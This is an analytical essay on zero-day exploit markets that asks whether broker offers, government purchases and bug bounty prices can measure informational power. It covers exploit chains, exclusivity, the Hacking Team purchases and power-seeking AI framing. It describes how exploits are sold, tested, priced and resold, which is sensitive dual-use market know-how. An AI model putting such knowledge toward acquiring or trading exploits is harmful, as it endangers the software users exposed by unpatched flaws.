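# Market prices for zero-day vulnerabilities as a measure of informational power

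## What a zero-day vulnerability is, and what it would mean to count it as power

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. The name means that the maker has had zero days to work on a repair. A person who finds such a flaw holds a secret that others will pay for. Software companies buy it to fix their products, while governments buy it to get into other people's phones and networks. Firms called brokers buy this knowledge from finders and resell it to governments, and some have published the prices they offer.

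*Informational power* here means the ability to affect outcomes that comes from knowing what others do not. A negotiator who knows the other side's lowest offer has it, and so does a general who knows where the enemy will land, but neither could look up what that knowledge would sell for. Knowledge of software flaws is one of the few kinds that people regularly put a price on, which makes it a natural test of whether money can measure informational power at all.

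### Four things called a bug

People use "bug" loosely to mean a flaw, the code that exploits it, several such pieces of code chained together, or the access they provide. Buyers do not pay the same price for all of these, so each needs its own name.

A bug is a mistake in a program. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 exploits from a private group of researchers, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. By those estimates, a program of ten million lines would still contain at least 300 bugs after the best review. Some bugs, such as a misplaced button, pose no security risk. A bug that weakens security is a vulnerability, but some vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker, because no route through the program reaches the faulty code or because the flaw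 can only be used to crash the machine.

An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. In the RAND records, turning a usable flaw into a finished exploit took a median of 22 days. That is quick, but too slow for a buyer who wants to act next week. Such a buyer will pay for the code and may have no use for a description of the flaw.

One exploit is often not enough to take over a modern phone, because the makers isolate each app from the rest of the system. An attacker who gets into a messaging app needs another exploit to get out of it, and perhaps a third to take over the underlying system. Exploits combined in this way are called an exploit chain. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-day attacks, report that several chains discovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities. They say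 this is one reason the number of phone zero-days they tracked in attacks rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Counting vulnerabilities is therefore a poor way to measure what anyone can do with them. Three vulnerabilities may give an attacker control of a phone if they can be combined but no access at all if they can't, and a chain can stop working when the maker fixes just one of the vulnerabilities in it.

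The chain only gives an attacker access to somebody else's device. Ablon and Bogart distinguish the exploit, which gets the attacker in, from the implant, a separate program that stays on the device and does something there, such as copying messages or damaging equipment. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-day vulnerabilities in Microsoft software to reach its target. The part that did the damage was separate work, so somebody who had only the four exploits would still have had much left to build.

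### One flaw from discovery to fix

Suppose a popular messaging app mishandles one kind of picture file. In January a researcher, Ana, notices this. The company that makes the app doesn't know about the flaw, so it is a zero-day vulnerability. By February she has an exploit for it, and by April she has found two more flaws, in the phone's own software, and combined all three into a chain that takes over the whole phone.

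In May, a researcher in another country who has never heard of Ana finds the same picture flaw. Independent discovery of the same vulnerability by a second party is called a collision. Ana's code still works as well as it did the day before, and she has no way of knowing that someone else has found the flaw.

The second researcher tells the company about the flaw in June. In July the company releases a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, along with a public notice. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that the public knows about it but some machines are still vulnerable (n is the number of days that have passed). TechTarget's entry *zero-day vulnerability* gives "one-day" as another name. Ana's chain still works on phones whose owners haven't installed the update, though there will be fewer of them each week. It no longer works on updated phones, because the patch removed the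 first flaw it relied on. As far as she knows, nobody else has found the other two flaws, so she may have a working chain again if she can find a new way into an app.

In practice, some makers never issue a patch. Writing from inside the offensive security business, d'Antoine (2026) points out in *Introducing the Half-Day* that a customer can then keep using the flaw after it becomes public, at a higher risk of getting caught. Collisions are also hard to recognise from outside. Charrier and colleagues describe a flaw, catalogued publicly as CVE-2025-8088, that a Russian-linked criminal group used in July 2025, in the same period as other attackers. Perhaps they found it separately, but they could equally have had a common supplier who sold it or passed it on more than once, in which case there was no collision.

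Sources define "zero-day" differently. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers any attack on a previously unknown vulnerability but doesn't specify who it must be unknown to. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, gives several definitions of a zero-day exploit: one released before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix is available, or before the public knows. Ana's flaw in late June, when the company knew about it but had not finished its patch, meets the second and third definitions but not the first.

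Google's definition is the more awkward one for measuring what people hold. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw as a zero-day only if somebody maliciously used it before a patch was public, and on that basis they tracked 90 in 2025. Ablon and Bogart call Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a cryptographic library used by millions of websites, a zero-day up to its disclosure in 2014, and add that many people suspect attackers used it in that time. Without proof of such use, Google would not count it. Google would not count Ana's chain either while she kept it to herself. Public tallies therefore cover flaws that attackers used and defenders then noticed, whereas a seller's stock consists largely of flaws that defenders have not yet noticed. The plain definition, a flaw unknown to the maker and unfixed, fits the market because buyers pay, in d'Antoine's account, on the assumption that only they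 and the supplier know about the flaw.

### Who pays, and for what

Software makers want to fix flaws, so many of them run bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw to the company. Once the company releases a patch and people install it, the flaw is no longer a secret that anyone can use.

Brokers buy zero-day exploits to resell them, so they need the vulnerabilities to stay secret. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* includes a survey of public price lists from early 2026, with Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, as one example. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), an investigation of such intermediaries, treats them as essential connectors in the supply chain and their opacity as a gap in current policy. That opacity also makes measurement harder, because a researcher who sells to a broker may never learn who the final customer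 was or what that customer paid.

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) lists the usual reasons governments want access: to protect against international threats, steal secrets, and disrupt adversaries. But a government's own citizens run the same software as its targets. Healey and Daniel recount that some flaws were so dangerous that the US National Security Agency's own hackers wanted to tell the maker. The same state can therefore buy access in one case and report a flaw for free in another.

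Two kinds of participant fit this scheme less neatly. Commercial surveillance vendors resemble brokers, but they build exploits into finished spying products before selling them to governments. In 2025, for the first time since Google began tracking, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Criminals also use zero-days (nine of the 90, by the same count) and sometimes buy them on a black market, where reliable prices are even harder to find.

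"The price of a vulnerability" is therefore incomplete without saying what the buyer is paying for. Bounty programs pay to end a flaw's secrecy and governments pay to keep it secret, so there is no reason to expect the two prices to agree, even for the same flaw in the same week.

### The trade since 2005

Organised buying from outside researchers was still new when TippingPoint, a division of the network company 3Com, opened the Zero Day Initiative in July 2005. The programme bought flaws from independent finders and passed them to the makers for repair, and still does under a different owner. Two years later a Swiss company, WabiSabiLabi, tried an open marketplace with auctions, fixed prices and exclusive sales. By the end of September 2007 it had received 128 vulnerabilities and traded eight, and none of the fifteen on offer had a bid. A year after that its co-founder, Roberto Preatoni,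 conceded that the idea had appealed to researchers but to very few buyers. The business moved into private deals instead. In 2015 the founders of Vupen, a French seller of exploits, launched Zerodium, the first broker to publish a full price list. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Zerodium refined what it bought and resold it to a small circle of vetted clients, mostly intelligence and police agencies in NATO countries, until it lost its advantage to richer competitors such as Crowdfense and faster updates from Apple and Google. In January 2025 it replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key.

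The auction was small, but its failure matters because open bidding is the standard way to find out what something is worth, and it never took hold in this market. One likely reason is that exploits are hard to show to buyers. D'Antoine observes that customers generally cannot inspect an exploit before they buy it, and a seller who described a flaw well enough to start a bidding war would help everyone else find it. Publicly visible prices come mostly from posted offers, bounty tables and occasional leaks.

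### Money as a measure of power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. He suggests that one way to think of power is as the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them will achieve the agent's goal. For now, we can informally define an agent's power as the range of aims it could achieve. The agent may be a person, a company, a state or an AI system.

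Nobody knows how to count a range of aims directly. Money is much easier to count, and it buys many of the other useful resources on Carlsmith's list, which includes material goods, computing power, energy and skilled labour. This is the appeal of a monetary power proxy, which estimates an agent's power by adding up the monetary value of what it holds or controls. The proxy gives a single number that can be compared between agents and tracked over time, but it leaves out any holding that has not been assigned a monetary value.

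Suppose two agents each have 100 dollars, and one also has a working exploit chain for a current phone. Both score 100 on a proxy that counts only cash, even though the agent with the chain could, given an implant and a target, read a minister's messages or track a journalist around a city. The obvious fix is to add the chain's market price to that agent's score. Brokers have advertised millions of dollars for such chains, so nearly the whole score would then depend on one uncertain figure.

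The holder in this example might well be an AI model. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke of ProPublica describe a Microsoft meeting about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in a story that Techdirt republished in August 2026. In April, the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, and it was finding bugs faster than the engineers could patch them. Microsoft received the findings so that it could fix the bugs. For some days or weeks, the findings were still the kind of knowledge that other buyers pay for, and a measure of cash or computing power would not have included them.

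Whether a price can fill the gap depends on whether one is available for the holding in question, and on which price is relevant. It could be what a broker advertises, what a government has paid, or what the maker would pay to have the flaw reported.

The price may also be unstable. Ana's chain lost most of its value in July because of what a stranger and a software company did. If her score had included the chain, her measured power would have fallen sharply without her doing or losing anything, and it would have been too high since May, when the second finder appeared.

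An exploit chain's advertised price may understate or overstate the power it gives a particular agent. It may be too low because a well-placed exploit can do things that no broker would pay for in full. But Ablon and Bogart write that "any serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target". If that is right, a wealthy agent gains little from a chain it already has, since it could have bought another, and the price may overstate what the chain adds. An agent with 100 dollars could not buy another, so for that agent the same price may be far too low. It may instead be far too high if no broker would deal with the agent and it has no means of using the chain.

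## The record of prices: broker offers, government purchases and bug bounties

Adding an exploit to a score measured in money requires a price for it, and there are many published figures. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which a set of AI research agents compiled, lists about 150. Few of them record a payment for a single exploit. The rest include brokers' advertised offers, asking prices on criminal forums, contest prizes, and contracts for complete spying systems with installation and support. Known payments are scarce partly because buyers are secretive and partly because exploits are awkward to sell.

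### Selling a secret without showing it

A buyer wants to know that the flaw is real, that the exploit is reliable, and that it works on the versions the targets run. But each answer helps the buyer find the flaw without paying, as Miller explained in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007) after trying to sell two exploits. For example, if a seller says that every version since a certain release has the flaw, the buyer can look for the flaw by comparing that release with the one before it.

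A demonstration doesn't solve this, because the seller could fake the attack on their own machine and the buyer could record it on theirs. Miller's best suggestion was to meet in person. The buyer brings the software on disks and installs it on the seller's computer, the seller attacks it over a cable, and the seller takes the computer home. He admitted that this was slow and expensive, and that a seller with rigged hardware could still cheat.

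In August 2006, when a buyer had his exploit but had not yet paid him, Miller posted a hash of it to a public mailing list inside a nonsense email. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that doesn't reveal its contents, but anyone who later sees the file can check that it matches. If the buyer had claimed the discovery, Miller could have proved that he had the exploit first, though he still might not have been paid.

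Buyers of exploits usually get a test period. The best evidence of how these periods work comes from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments and whose email archive was stolen by an intruder in 2015. Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* uses the emails to reconstruct how the company bought exploits. In its first purchase from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, the company had three days to check that the exploit worked on the advertised targets. It offered to fly him to Milan to watch the tests, but he trusted the company to run them without him. A draft deal with a broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, allowed two weeks for testing.

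Testing proved worthwhile when Hacking Team found that an exploit for Adobe's PDF reader failed on the newest version of Windows. The broker replied that the specification had not mentioned that version, and the developer offered to add support for it for another 30,000 dollars.

Payment typically came after delivery and testing, so the buyer had working code for some days before the seller was paid. This requires trust, which affects the price. Miller attributed his one completed sale to personal contacts. *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits*, a Kaspersky presentation on criminal forums, lists the seller's reputation among the factors that set a price. Two people with the same exploit could therefore get quite different sums for it, which makes it harder to infer a holder's power from the price.

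### How far to trust each kind of number

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | Peter Williams's sales to the Russian broker Operation Zero | A payment between known parties |
| Leaked contract or email | Hacking Team's purchases | A payment or a negotiation, seen from one company's side |
| Official disclosure | Mexico's statement that it spent 61 million dollars on Pegasus, a spying product | A total for a whole product, rarely for one exploit |
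| Press report | The FBI's 900,000 dollars for one iPhone | A payment, if the reporters' sources were well placed |
| Broker offer | Price lists from Zerodium and Crowdfense | The most that a broker says it will pay |
| Forum asking price | 80,000 dollars for an exploit against the Joomla website software | What a seller hopes to get |
| Industry estimate | A Forbes chart from 2012 | Somebody's informed idea of the range |

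*Confirmed Historical Prices* sensibly ranks its evidence in roughly this order, but some of its entries are doubtful. It lists two of Hacking Team's negotiations as completed sales, one for 95,000 dollars and one for about 200,000, but Tsyrklevich's reading of the same emails suggests that neither sale went through. In the first case, the messages stopped before testing began, and the broker kept listing the exploit as available even though the sale was supposed to be exclusive. In the second, Hacking Team lost interest when it heard the price.

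Estimates can also change their meaning as people copy them. In 2012 Forbes printed a chart by the journalist Andy Greenberg with rough price ranges for exclusive sales: $100,000 to $250,000 for iOS, $60,000 to $120,000 for Windows, $30,000 to $60,000 for Android and $5,000 to $30,000 for Adobe Reader. Ten years later, *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) gave the same four ranges as examples of 2012 zero-day listings in a passage about prices on criminal marketplaces. The match is too exact to be a coincidence, but a reader who saw both would mistake them for independent evidence from two markets.

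The Hacking Team emails are strong evidence because nobody wrote them for publication, but they show the market from the position of a disadvantaged buyer. Many sellers dealt only with governments and turned the company away, so its suppliers were mostly small and little known. Vupen, the French exploit seller, told Hacking Team that good exploits cost about $100,000 and that selling them to its customers for $50,000 wasn't worth the trouble. The company's purchases, such as several non-exclusive exploits for Adobe's Flash player at around $40,000 each, were probably at the cheaper end of the market.

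The brokers' catalogues in the archive are weaker evidence of market prices than the purchases. Sellers gain by naming a high price, and Tsyrklevich notes that many of the exploits on offer never sold. Hacking Team paid 80,500 dollars for the PDF reader exploit, which the broker had listed at 100,000.

Even the best evidence comes from an unrepresentative sample. Court cases and leaks expose the deals that somebody failed to keep secret, so they miss purchases by a competent intelligence service from a discreet supplier. When the Atlantic Council interviewed exploit brokers and others in the trade in 2025, it had to keep them anonymous.

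### Payments on record

Miller's first sale is one of the few that a seller has described in full, and afterwards he still did not know what his exploit was worth. In June 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux program that an attacker could use over a network. A dispute with his former employer, the US National Security Agency (NSA), over whether the flaw was classified delayed him until July 2006. A friend with government contacts, who would receive a tenth of the proceeds, then offered the exploit to several agencies.

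One organisation offered Miller 10,000 dollars for the exploit. The same summer, he asked a second for 80,000, and it agreed on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. After two weeks he settled for 50,000 without that condition, and the cheque arrived in September. Because the buyer had agreed to 80,000 so quickly, Miller suspected he had asked too little, and he thought he could have been off by a factor of ten.

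In his second attempt, in January 2007, he helped an acquaintance try to sell an exploit for Microsoft PowerPoint. He guessed it might bring 50,000 dollars from a government or 20,000 from a company. Offers started at 5,000. He had agreed on 12,000 with a security company when he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery, and the sale fell through.

The FBI's payment is much larger and harder to interpret. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, which relies on a 2021 Washington Post story, the bureau paid Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, 900,000 dollars in March 2016 to get past the passcode of an iPhone 5C in the San Bernardino shooting case. The FBI already had the phone, so it didn't need remote access, the feature brokers pay most for. Yet it paid more than the 500,000 dollars that Zerodium had offered researchers a few months earlier for a remote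 iPhone exploit chain.

The FBI may have paid more because it was a final customer, so the price covered the supplier's work and profit as well as the researcher's secret. It also wanted one particular phone opened during a live investigation. Government purchasing habits may also raise the price. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argues in *Crash exploit and burn* that US purchasing puts so much weight on accuracy, trust and stealth that it leans too far towards expensive exploits. She says Chinese agencies contract more loosely and get more use out of flaws that are already public. If so, the two governments could pay very different amounts for the same access.

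A leaked US intelligence budget for 2013 set aside 25.1 million dollars for the NSA's covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. *Confirmed Historical Prices* divides this by going rates of 40,000 to 250,000 dollars to estimate that the money would buy 100 to 600 exploits a year. This assumes that the agency bought exploits individually at those rates, but it may well have bought subscriptions instead. In 2011, the American firm Endgame sold a package of 25 zero-days a year for 2.5 million dollars, or 100,000 dollars each. The budgeted amount also excludes any vulnerabilities that the NSA's own staff found. At the iPhone exploit prices that Crowdfense advertised in 2024, 25.1 million dollars would buy three to five exploits.

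### What brokers advertise

Broker lists are the only price records that outsiders can follow over time. Zerodium published its first price list on 18 November 2015 (Paganini, 2015, *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*). The table gives the top advertised price for three common targets, in millions of dollars, with the Forbes estimates as a starting point.

| List | iPhone | Android phone | Chrome browser |
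|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes chart, 2012 | 0.1–0.25 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.08–0.2 |
| Zerodium, November 2015 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Zerodium, 2019 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Crowdfense, 2019 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Operation Zero, September 2023 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | 5–7 | 5 | 3 |

These sums are for the best exploits. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the highest prices go to exploit chains that work remotely and reliably on current versions, need no click from the victim, persist on the device, and run little risk of detection. A chain that lacks one of these features may fetch far less. Operation Zero's offer is an extreme case, ranging from 200,000 to 20 million dollars. CPO Magazine considered the lower figure much closer to typical prices for phone exploits.

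Some lists may also be too low. Operation Zero defended its figure by claiming that competitors had not updated their public prices for some time and already paid more for the best exploits. It had an obvious interest in that claim, but the Hacking Team emails contain something similar. Adriel Desautels, who ran the American broker Netragard, told the company that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost over a million dollars, at least twice the standing price on Zerodium's first list. (He thought such exploits were overpriced.)

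The usual figure for growth comes from *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022). According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, the study found that brokers' maximum advertised prices rose by about 44% a year, which means they doubled roughly every 23 months. Individual prices rose far less regularly. Zerodium's iPhone price quadrupled between November 2015 and January 2019, or about 55% a year, and its Android price rose twenty-five-fold by September 2019, or well over 100% a year. Crowdfense's top iPhone price grew by only 18% a year between 2019 and 2024.

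If a monetary power proxy used these ceilings, an agent with one iPhone exploit chain in 2019 and an equally good one in 2024 would appear to have become much more powerful, even though it could still take over only one kind of phone. The increase would mostly reflect the higher cost of getting such a chain. The clearest sign of this is the month in which Android prices overtook iPhone prices.

On 3 September 2019 Zerodium announced that it would pay more for Android than for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, for the first time. It offered up to 2.5 million dollars for an Android exploit chain that needs no click, compared with 2 million for an iOS one. At the same time, it cut its price for iPhone chains that need one click. Security Affairs (2019) carried the explanation that Google and Samsung had made Android so much safer that full chains had become very hard and slow to develop. CERT-EU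 (2019), the security team for the European Union's institutions, agreed and pointed to the release of Android 10 that month. An Android chain was harder to replace in September than in August, though it gave its holder no more access.

A Chinese price list shows the same pattern. Trend Micro recovered old prices from the Nvwa Project, a buyer active in 2020, and found that flaws in edge devices cost much less than exploits for endpoints (phones and computers). Edge devices are the routers and gateways between an organisation's network and the internet. An attacker who controls one may be able to reach everything behind it, so a lack of usefulness is unlikely to explain the low price.

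Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, told Tech Monitor that it was unclear how much of the advertised price researchers receive. He cited the Hacking Team leak as evidence that payments came in stages and could stop early. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, Dellago and colleagues found that sales close at 30 to 70% of the advertised maximum. At that rate, an iPhone exploit that Crowdfense advertises at $7 million would sell for between $2.1 million and $4.9 million.

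Brokers' fees can't explain a discount that large, since brokers who work on commission report taking about 15 to 17%. Perhaps most exploits don't fully meet the advertised requirements. In that case the discount reflects quality, and a seller with an exploit chain that does meet them might get the full price.

### Asking prices on criminal forums

Criminals also advertise exploits in places where researchers can read the adverts. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied adverts for zero-day exploits posted between January and October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32% were for exploits in Microsoft products and 15% for exploits in the website software WordPress, mostly in its add-ons. About a third of the adverts offered a way to run code remotely on someone else's machine. Another 27% were for exploits that give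 an attacker who already has access to a machine more control over it.

In a quarter of the adverts, the seller claimed that the exploit worked on current versions. The study includes no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. Some deals closed in less than six hours, leaving little time for the kind of testing that Hacking Team did. By contrast, a broker told Miller in 2007 that sales to his better-paying buyers usually took one or two months.

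CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the flaws on sale in the study never received a public description. These may be real flaws that the software's makers still don't know about, in which case criminals know about many flaws that no public count includes. But some of the exploits on offer may not exist, which would also explain why no public description appeared. Anna Pavlovskaya, an analyst quoted in Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero day vulnerabilities*, warns that some offers are fake or incomplete, and that much of the real trade probably happens in private.

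Kaspersky looked at more than 20 listings and found an average price of around 100,000 dollars for exploits that run code remotely. Its presentation gives an average of about 60,000 dollars for those that extend an attacker's control of a machine, with zero-day examples from 60,000 to 250,000. In May 2026 Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded a seller who wanted 80,000 dollars for a Joomla exploit. Zerodium had offered up to 100,000 dollars for such an exploit in 2019, so the asking price was at least believable.

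Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian criminal market from the inside and found that exploit prices there were as high as legitimate bounties or higher. That is some reason to think the forum figures aren't entirely invented. But they are still asking prices, and a forum seller with nothing to deliver can ask for as much as an honest one.

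### What a bug bounty pays for

A software maker pays a bounty so it can fix the flaw. A polished exploit that works silently on every version is useful to it only as proof that the flaw is real. The most it should pay depends on the harm it expects to avoid, much of which falls on its customers. An attacker's gain doesn't directly affect this limit.

Finders also accept less from makers than they might get elsewhere. *Privatizing Cybersecurity* (Sales, 2018) calls the trade with makers the white market and finds that it has low prices and high transaction costs. Reputation makes up part of the difference, because a researcher can put a bounty on a CV, which is difficult with a secret sale to a government. In formal models of bounties, such as the one that *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) builds on, the researcher's reward is the bounty plus a reputational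 gain.

There is evidence that money motivates many bug bounty hunters less than other rewards do. Oyama and colleagues cite work by Sridhar and Ng, who examined over 3,800 months of programme data from the bounty platform HackerOne and found that the supply of reports responds only weakly to bounty size. If a software maker can get nearly as many reports for a lower reward, its bounty table is a poor guide to the reports' value, even to the maker.

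Language models have changed this trade by making it easy to write plausible reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. The queue at Bugcrowd, another platform, grew by 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports. Months earlier, the lead maintainer had acknowledged that even a smaller reward would deter some highly skilled researchers.

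Other programmes stayed open but made it harder to submit reports. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam, but returns it if the researcher made an honest mistake. Since May 2026 GitHub has required a working demonstration of every bug. Node.js, a programming platform with a programme on HackerOne, went furthest and stopped accepting reports from researchers with no track record.

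Oyama and colleagues modelled whether such rules help the makers they are meant to protect. In the model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The maker's expected cost is

C = K(m·a·D + n·e·p) + β·n·s

where K is the probability that the released software still contains a severe flaw. There are m attackers, each with a chance a of finding it first and causing damage D. There are n experts, each with a chance e of finding it first and collecting the bounty p. Each expert puts in an amount s of search effort, and β is what it costs the maker to handle the reports that one unit of effort produces. Researchers join until the expected payoff only just covers the cost of taking part, which the authors call friction.

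More friction drives away researchers but not attackers, who never file reports. In the paper's main example, a rise in friction cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Those who stay work harder, but not enough to make up for those who leave, so attackers win the race more often. If reports cost nothing to read (β = 0), the maker's expected cost rises by about 9%. At β = 0.2, the saving on reading almost cancels the extra damage, and from about 0.21 upwards the saving is larger. The break-even point is higher for makers that would lose more from a breach, so added friction is more likely to hurt them.

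This assumes that the maker leaves its bounty unchanged. At the paper's chosen values, a maker that adjusts the bounty as it goes never gains from friction, because it could reduce the number of researchers itself by paying less.

The model covers only reports that come from experts' search effort. It leaves out junk reports, which are the reason the platforms introduced the rules, so a rule that stopped only junk would do better than the model predicts. Some rules also block good reports. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed passwords and keys, reported leaked private keys and received nothing, because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required it to carry out a real attack.

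These rules make a bounty table less reliable as a list of prices, because they widen the gap between the posted sum and what a finder can expect to receive. The finder must now put down a deposit or spend days on a demonstration first, and gets no bounty if somebody else has already reported the same flaw.

### One phone at one date

iPhone exploit prices in late 2025 allow a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of buyer. In October, Apple announced that it would double its top reward to 2 million dollars for exploit chains as capable as those in commercial spyware, with bonuses that could take a payment above 5 million. Crowdfense, a broker, offered 5 to 7 million for an iPhone zero-day. That figure dates from 2024, but Trend Micro found the 2024 programme still in place when it surveyed public lists in early 2026. Excluding bonuses, Crowdfense was offering 2.5 to 3.5 times as much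 as Apple.

The difference used to be much greater. In 2007 the programmes that bought flaws to get them fixed paid 2,000 to 10,000 dollars, while Miller's table of prices includes an estimate of 60,000 to 120,000 dollars for an Internet Explorer exploit, which is six to sixty times as much.

Both iPhone figures are maximum payouts. If brokers pay 30 to 70% of what they advertise and Apple pays in full, a finder might choose between 2 million dollars from Apple and 1.5 to 4.9 million from Crowdfense. Researchers who sell to Apple know who the buyer is and can talk about their work afterwards, so many would choose Apple even if the broker paid considerably more. That choice would reflect their preferences, so it would be poor evidence of what a government could do with the exploit.

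## Exclusivity: how the price changes when others hold the same knowledge

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* notes that the prices brokers advertise are for exclusive, working capability. Adding such a price to an agent's power score therefore assumes that nobody else holds the exploit. Neither the agent nor a buyer can usually check this.

### A promise, a fact and a belief

"Exclusive" can mean that the seller has promised to supply the exploit to nobody else, that nobody else knows about the flaw, or that the buyer believes nobody else does. An exclusive sale includes only the promise. Other people may still know about the flaw, and the buyer may be wrong about whether they do.

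Suppose Ana, the researcher with the phone exploit chain, sells it to a government in late May and keeps her promise not to resell it. Another researcher found her picture flaw earlier that month, so the buyer has an exclusive contract for a flaw that somebody else knows about. If Ana instead makes no promise but finds no other customer, and nobody else discovers the flaw, her only buyer gets real exclusivity at the lower price.

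Buyers decide what to pay based on who they believe knows about a vulnerability, and the contract covers only the seller's promise of exclusivity. How long the exploit keeps working depends on who actually knows. *Vulnerability Bazaar* (McKinney, 2007) describes vulnerabilities as keeping their peak value while very few people know about them. Buyers can't observe how many people know, so they look for clues. Miller listed the difficulty of finding a flaw among the factors that affect its price, because it indicates how soon someone else will find it.

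A seller's promise of exclusivity is weak because the seller still knows how the exploit works, even after deleting every file. Miller considered a contract that would make the seller return the money if the flaw became public through them, but he thought it would be extremely hard to prove that a seller had supplied a second customer or had reported the flaw to the maker under another name. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities, said of the results, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not." Miller thought the personal contacts behind his own sale had also reassured the buyer that he wouldn't resell.

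### What another holder costs

If ten agencies have the same working exploit, each can get into the same phones as a sole holder could. But every attack gives defenders a chance to notice the flaw, and once the maker fixes it, the exploit stops working for all ten.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance per year of exposing the flaw, independently of the others. The flaw then has a 90% chance of staying secret for the year with one holder, 73% with three, and 59% with five. A careful holder can't do much about the added risk, because it comes from other people's carelessness.

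In January 2014, Hacking Team bought a Flash exploit on non-exclusive terms from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer. According to Tsyrklevich, nobody discovered the flaw until the company's archive leaked in July 2015. The leak also exposed another of Toropov's Flash flaws. Any other customers who had bought those exploits lost them because of a break-in at Hacking Team, which they may not have known was also a customer.

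Other holders can also create problems for the buyer before the flaw is fixed. DeSombre Bernsen notes that when several parties use the same flaw, investigators may blame an attack on the wrong party. A rival government that holds the exploit can also use it against people in the buyer's own country who run the same software.

A holder loses much less by sharing a zero-day when a patch is coming, because the secrecy is about to end anyway. DeSombre Bernsen's sources describe a Chinese practice in which elite teams get a zero-day first and the government opens it to other groups after somebody discovers it. Her main example is a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. A Chinese group was already using it two days before a researcher reported it to Microsoft on 5 January 2021. Several other Chinese groups had joined in before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began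 the next day.

### Two price ratios

Some sellers quote separate prices for exclusive and non-exclusive sales, which shows roughly what they think exclusivity is worth. The best examples are again in the Hacking Team emails. Tsyrklevich reports that Toropov, whose non-exclusive Flash exploits cost 35,000 to 45,000 dollars each, charged about three times as much for exclusivity, or roughly 105,000 to 135,000 dollars. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked 105,000 dollars for a Firefox exploit with exclusivity and 84,000 without it, a discount of only 20%.

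A seller can make one exclusive sale at price E or several non-exclusive sales at price N. The two choices bring in the same amount when the number of non-exclusive buyers is

n = E / N

Toropov would need three non-exclusive sales to match the revenue from one exclusive sale. For the Firefox exploit, the number is 105,000 / 84,000 = 1.25, so the broker would break even on average with one certain buyer and a 25% chance of a second. If it found a second buyer, it would collect 168,000 dollars, 60% more than from an exclusive sale.

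Tsyrklevich takes Toropov's ratio as a sign that he often resold his non-exclusive exploits. The catalogue of Netragard, the American broker, provides some support for this, since it listed a Flash exploit with a description identical to one Toropov had sent Hacking Team. By the same reasoning, the Firefox broker probably saw little chance of a second sale. If it had been confident of finding two or three customers, it should have asked much more for exclusivity.

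But the gap between the ratios may have other causes. Flash and Firefox exploits may have had different numbers of potential buyers, and Tsyrklevich warns that their resale popularity is hard to compare. The Firefox prices were also opening quotes. The same broker had come down from 150,000 to 95,000 dollars on a Windows exploit, a cut of 37%, so haggling could change a price by more than the entire exclusivity discount. Hacking Team bought neither kind of exploit exclusively, so the exclusive prices in both ratios are quotes, not prices it paid.

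Payment terms also affect the break-even number of buyers. Toropov typically received about half the price at once and the rest over the next two months, provided that nobody patched the flaw. Extra customers make an early patch more likely, which puts every customer's later instalments at risk. If he expected to collect 95% of the price from a single exclusive buyer but only 85% from each of several buyers, his break-even number would rise from 3 to about 3.4. Hacking Team agreed to pay 39,000 dollars for one of his exploits in April 2015, but the software's maker patched the flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied a replacement for free.

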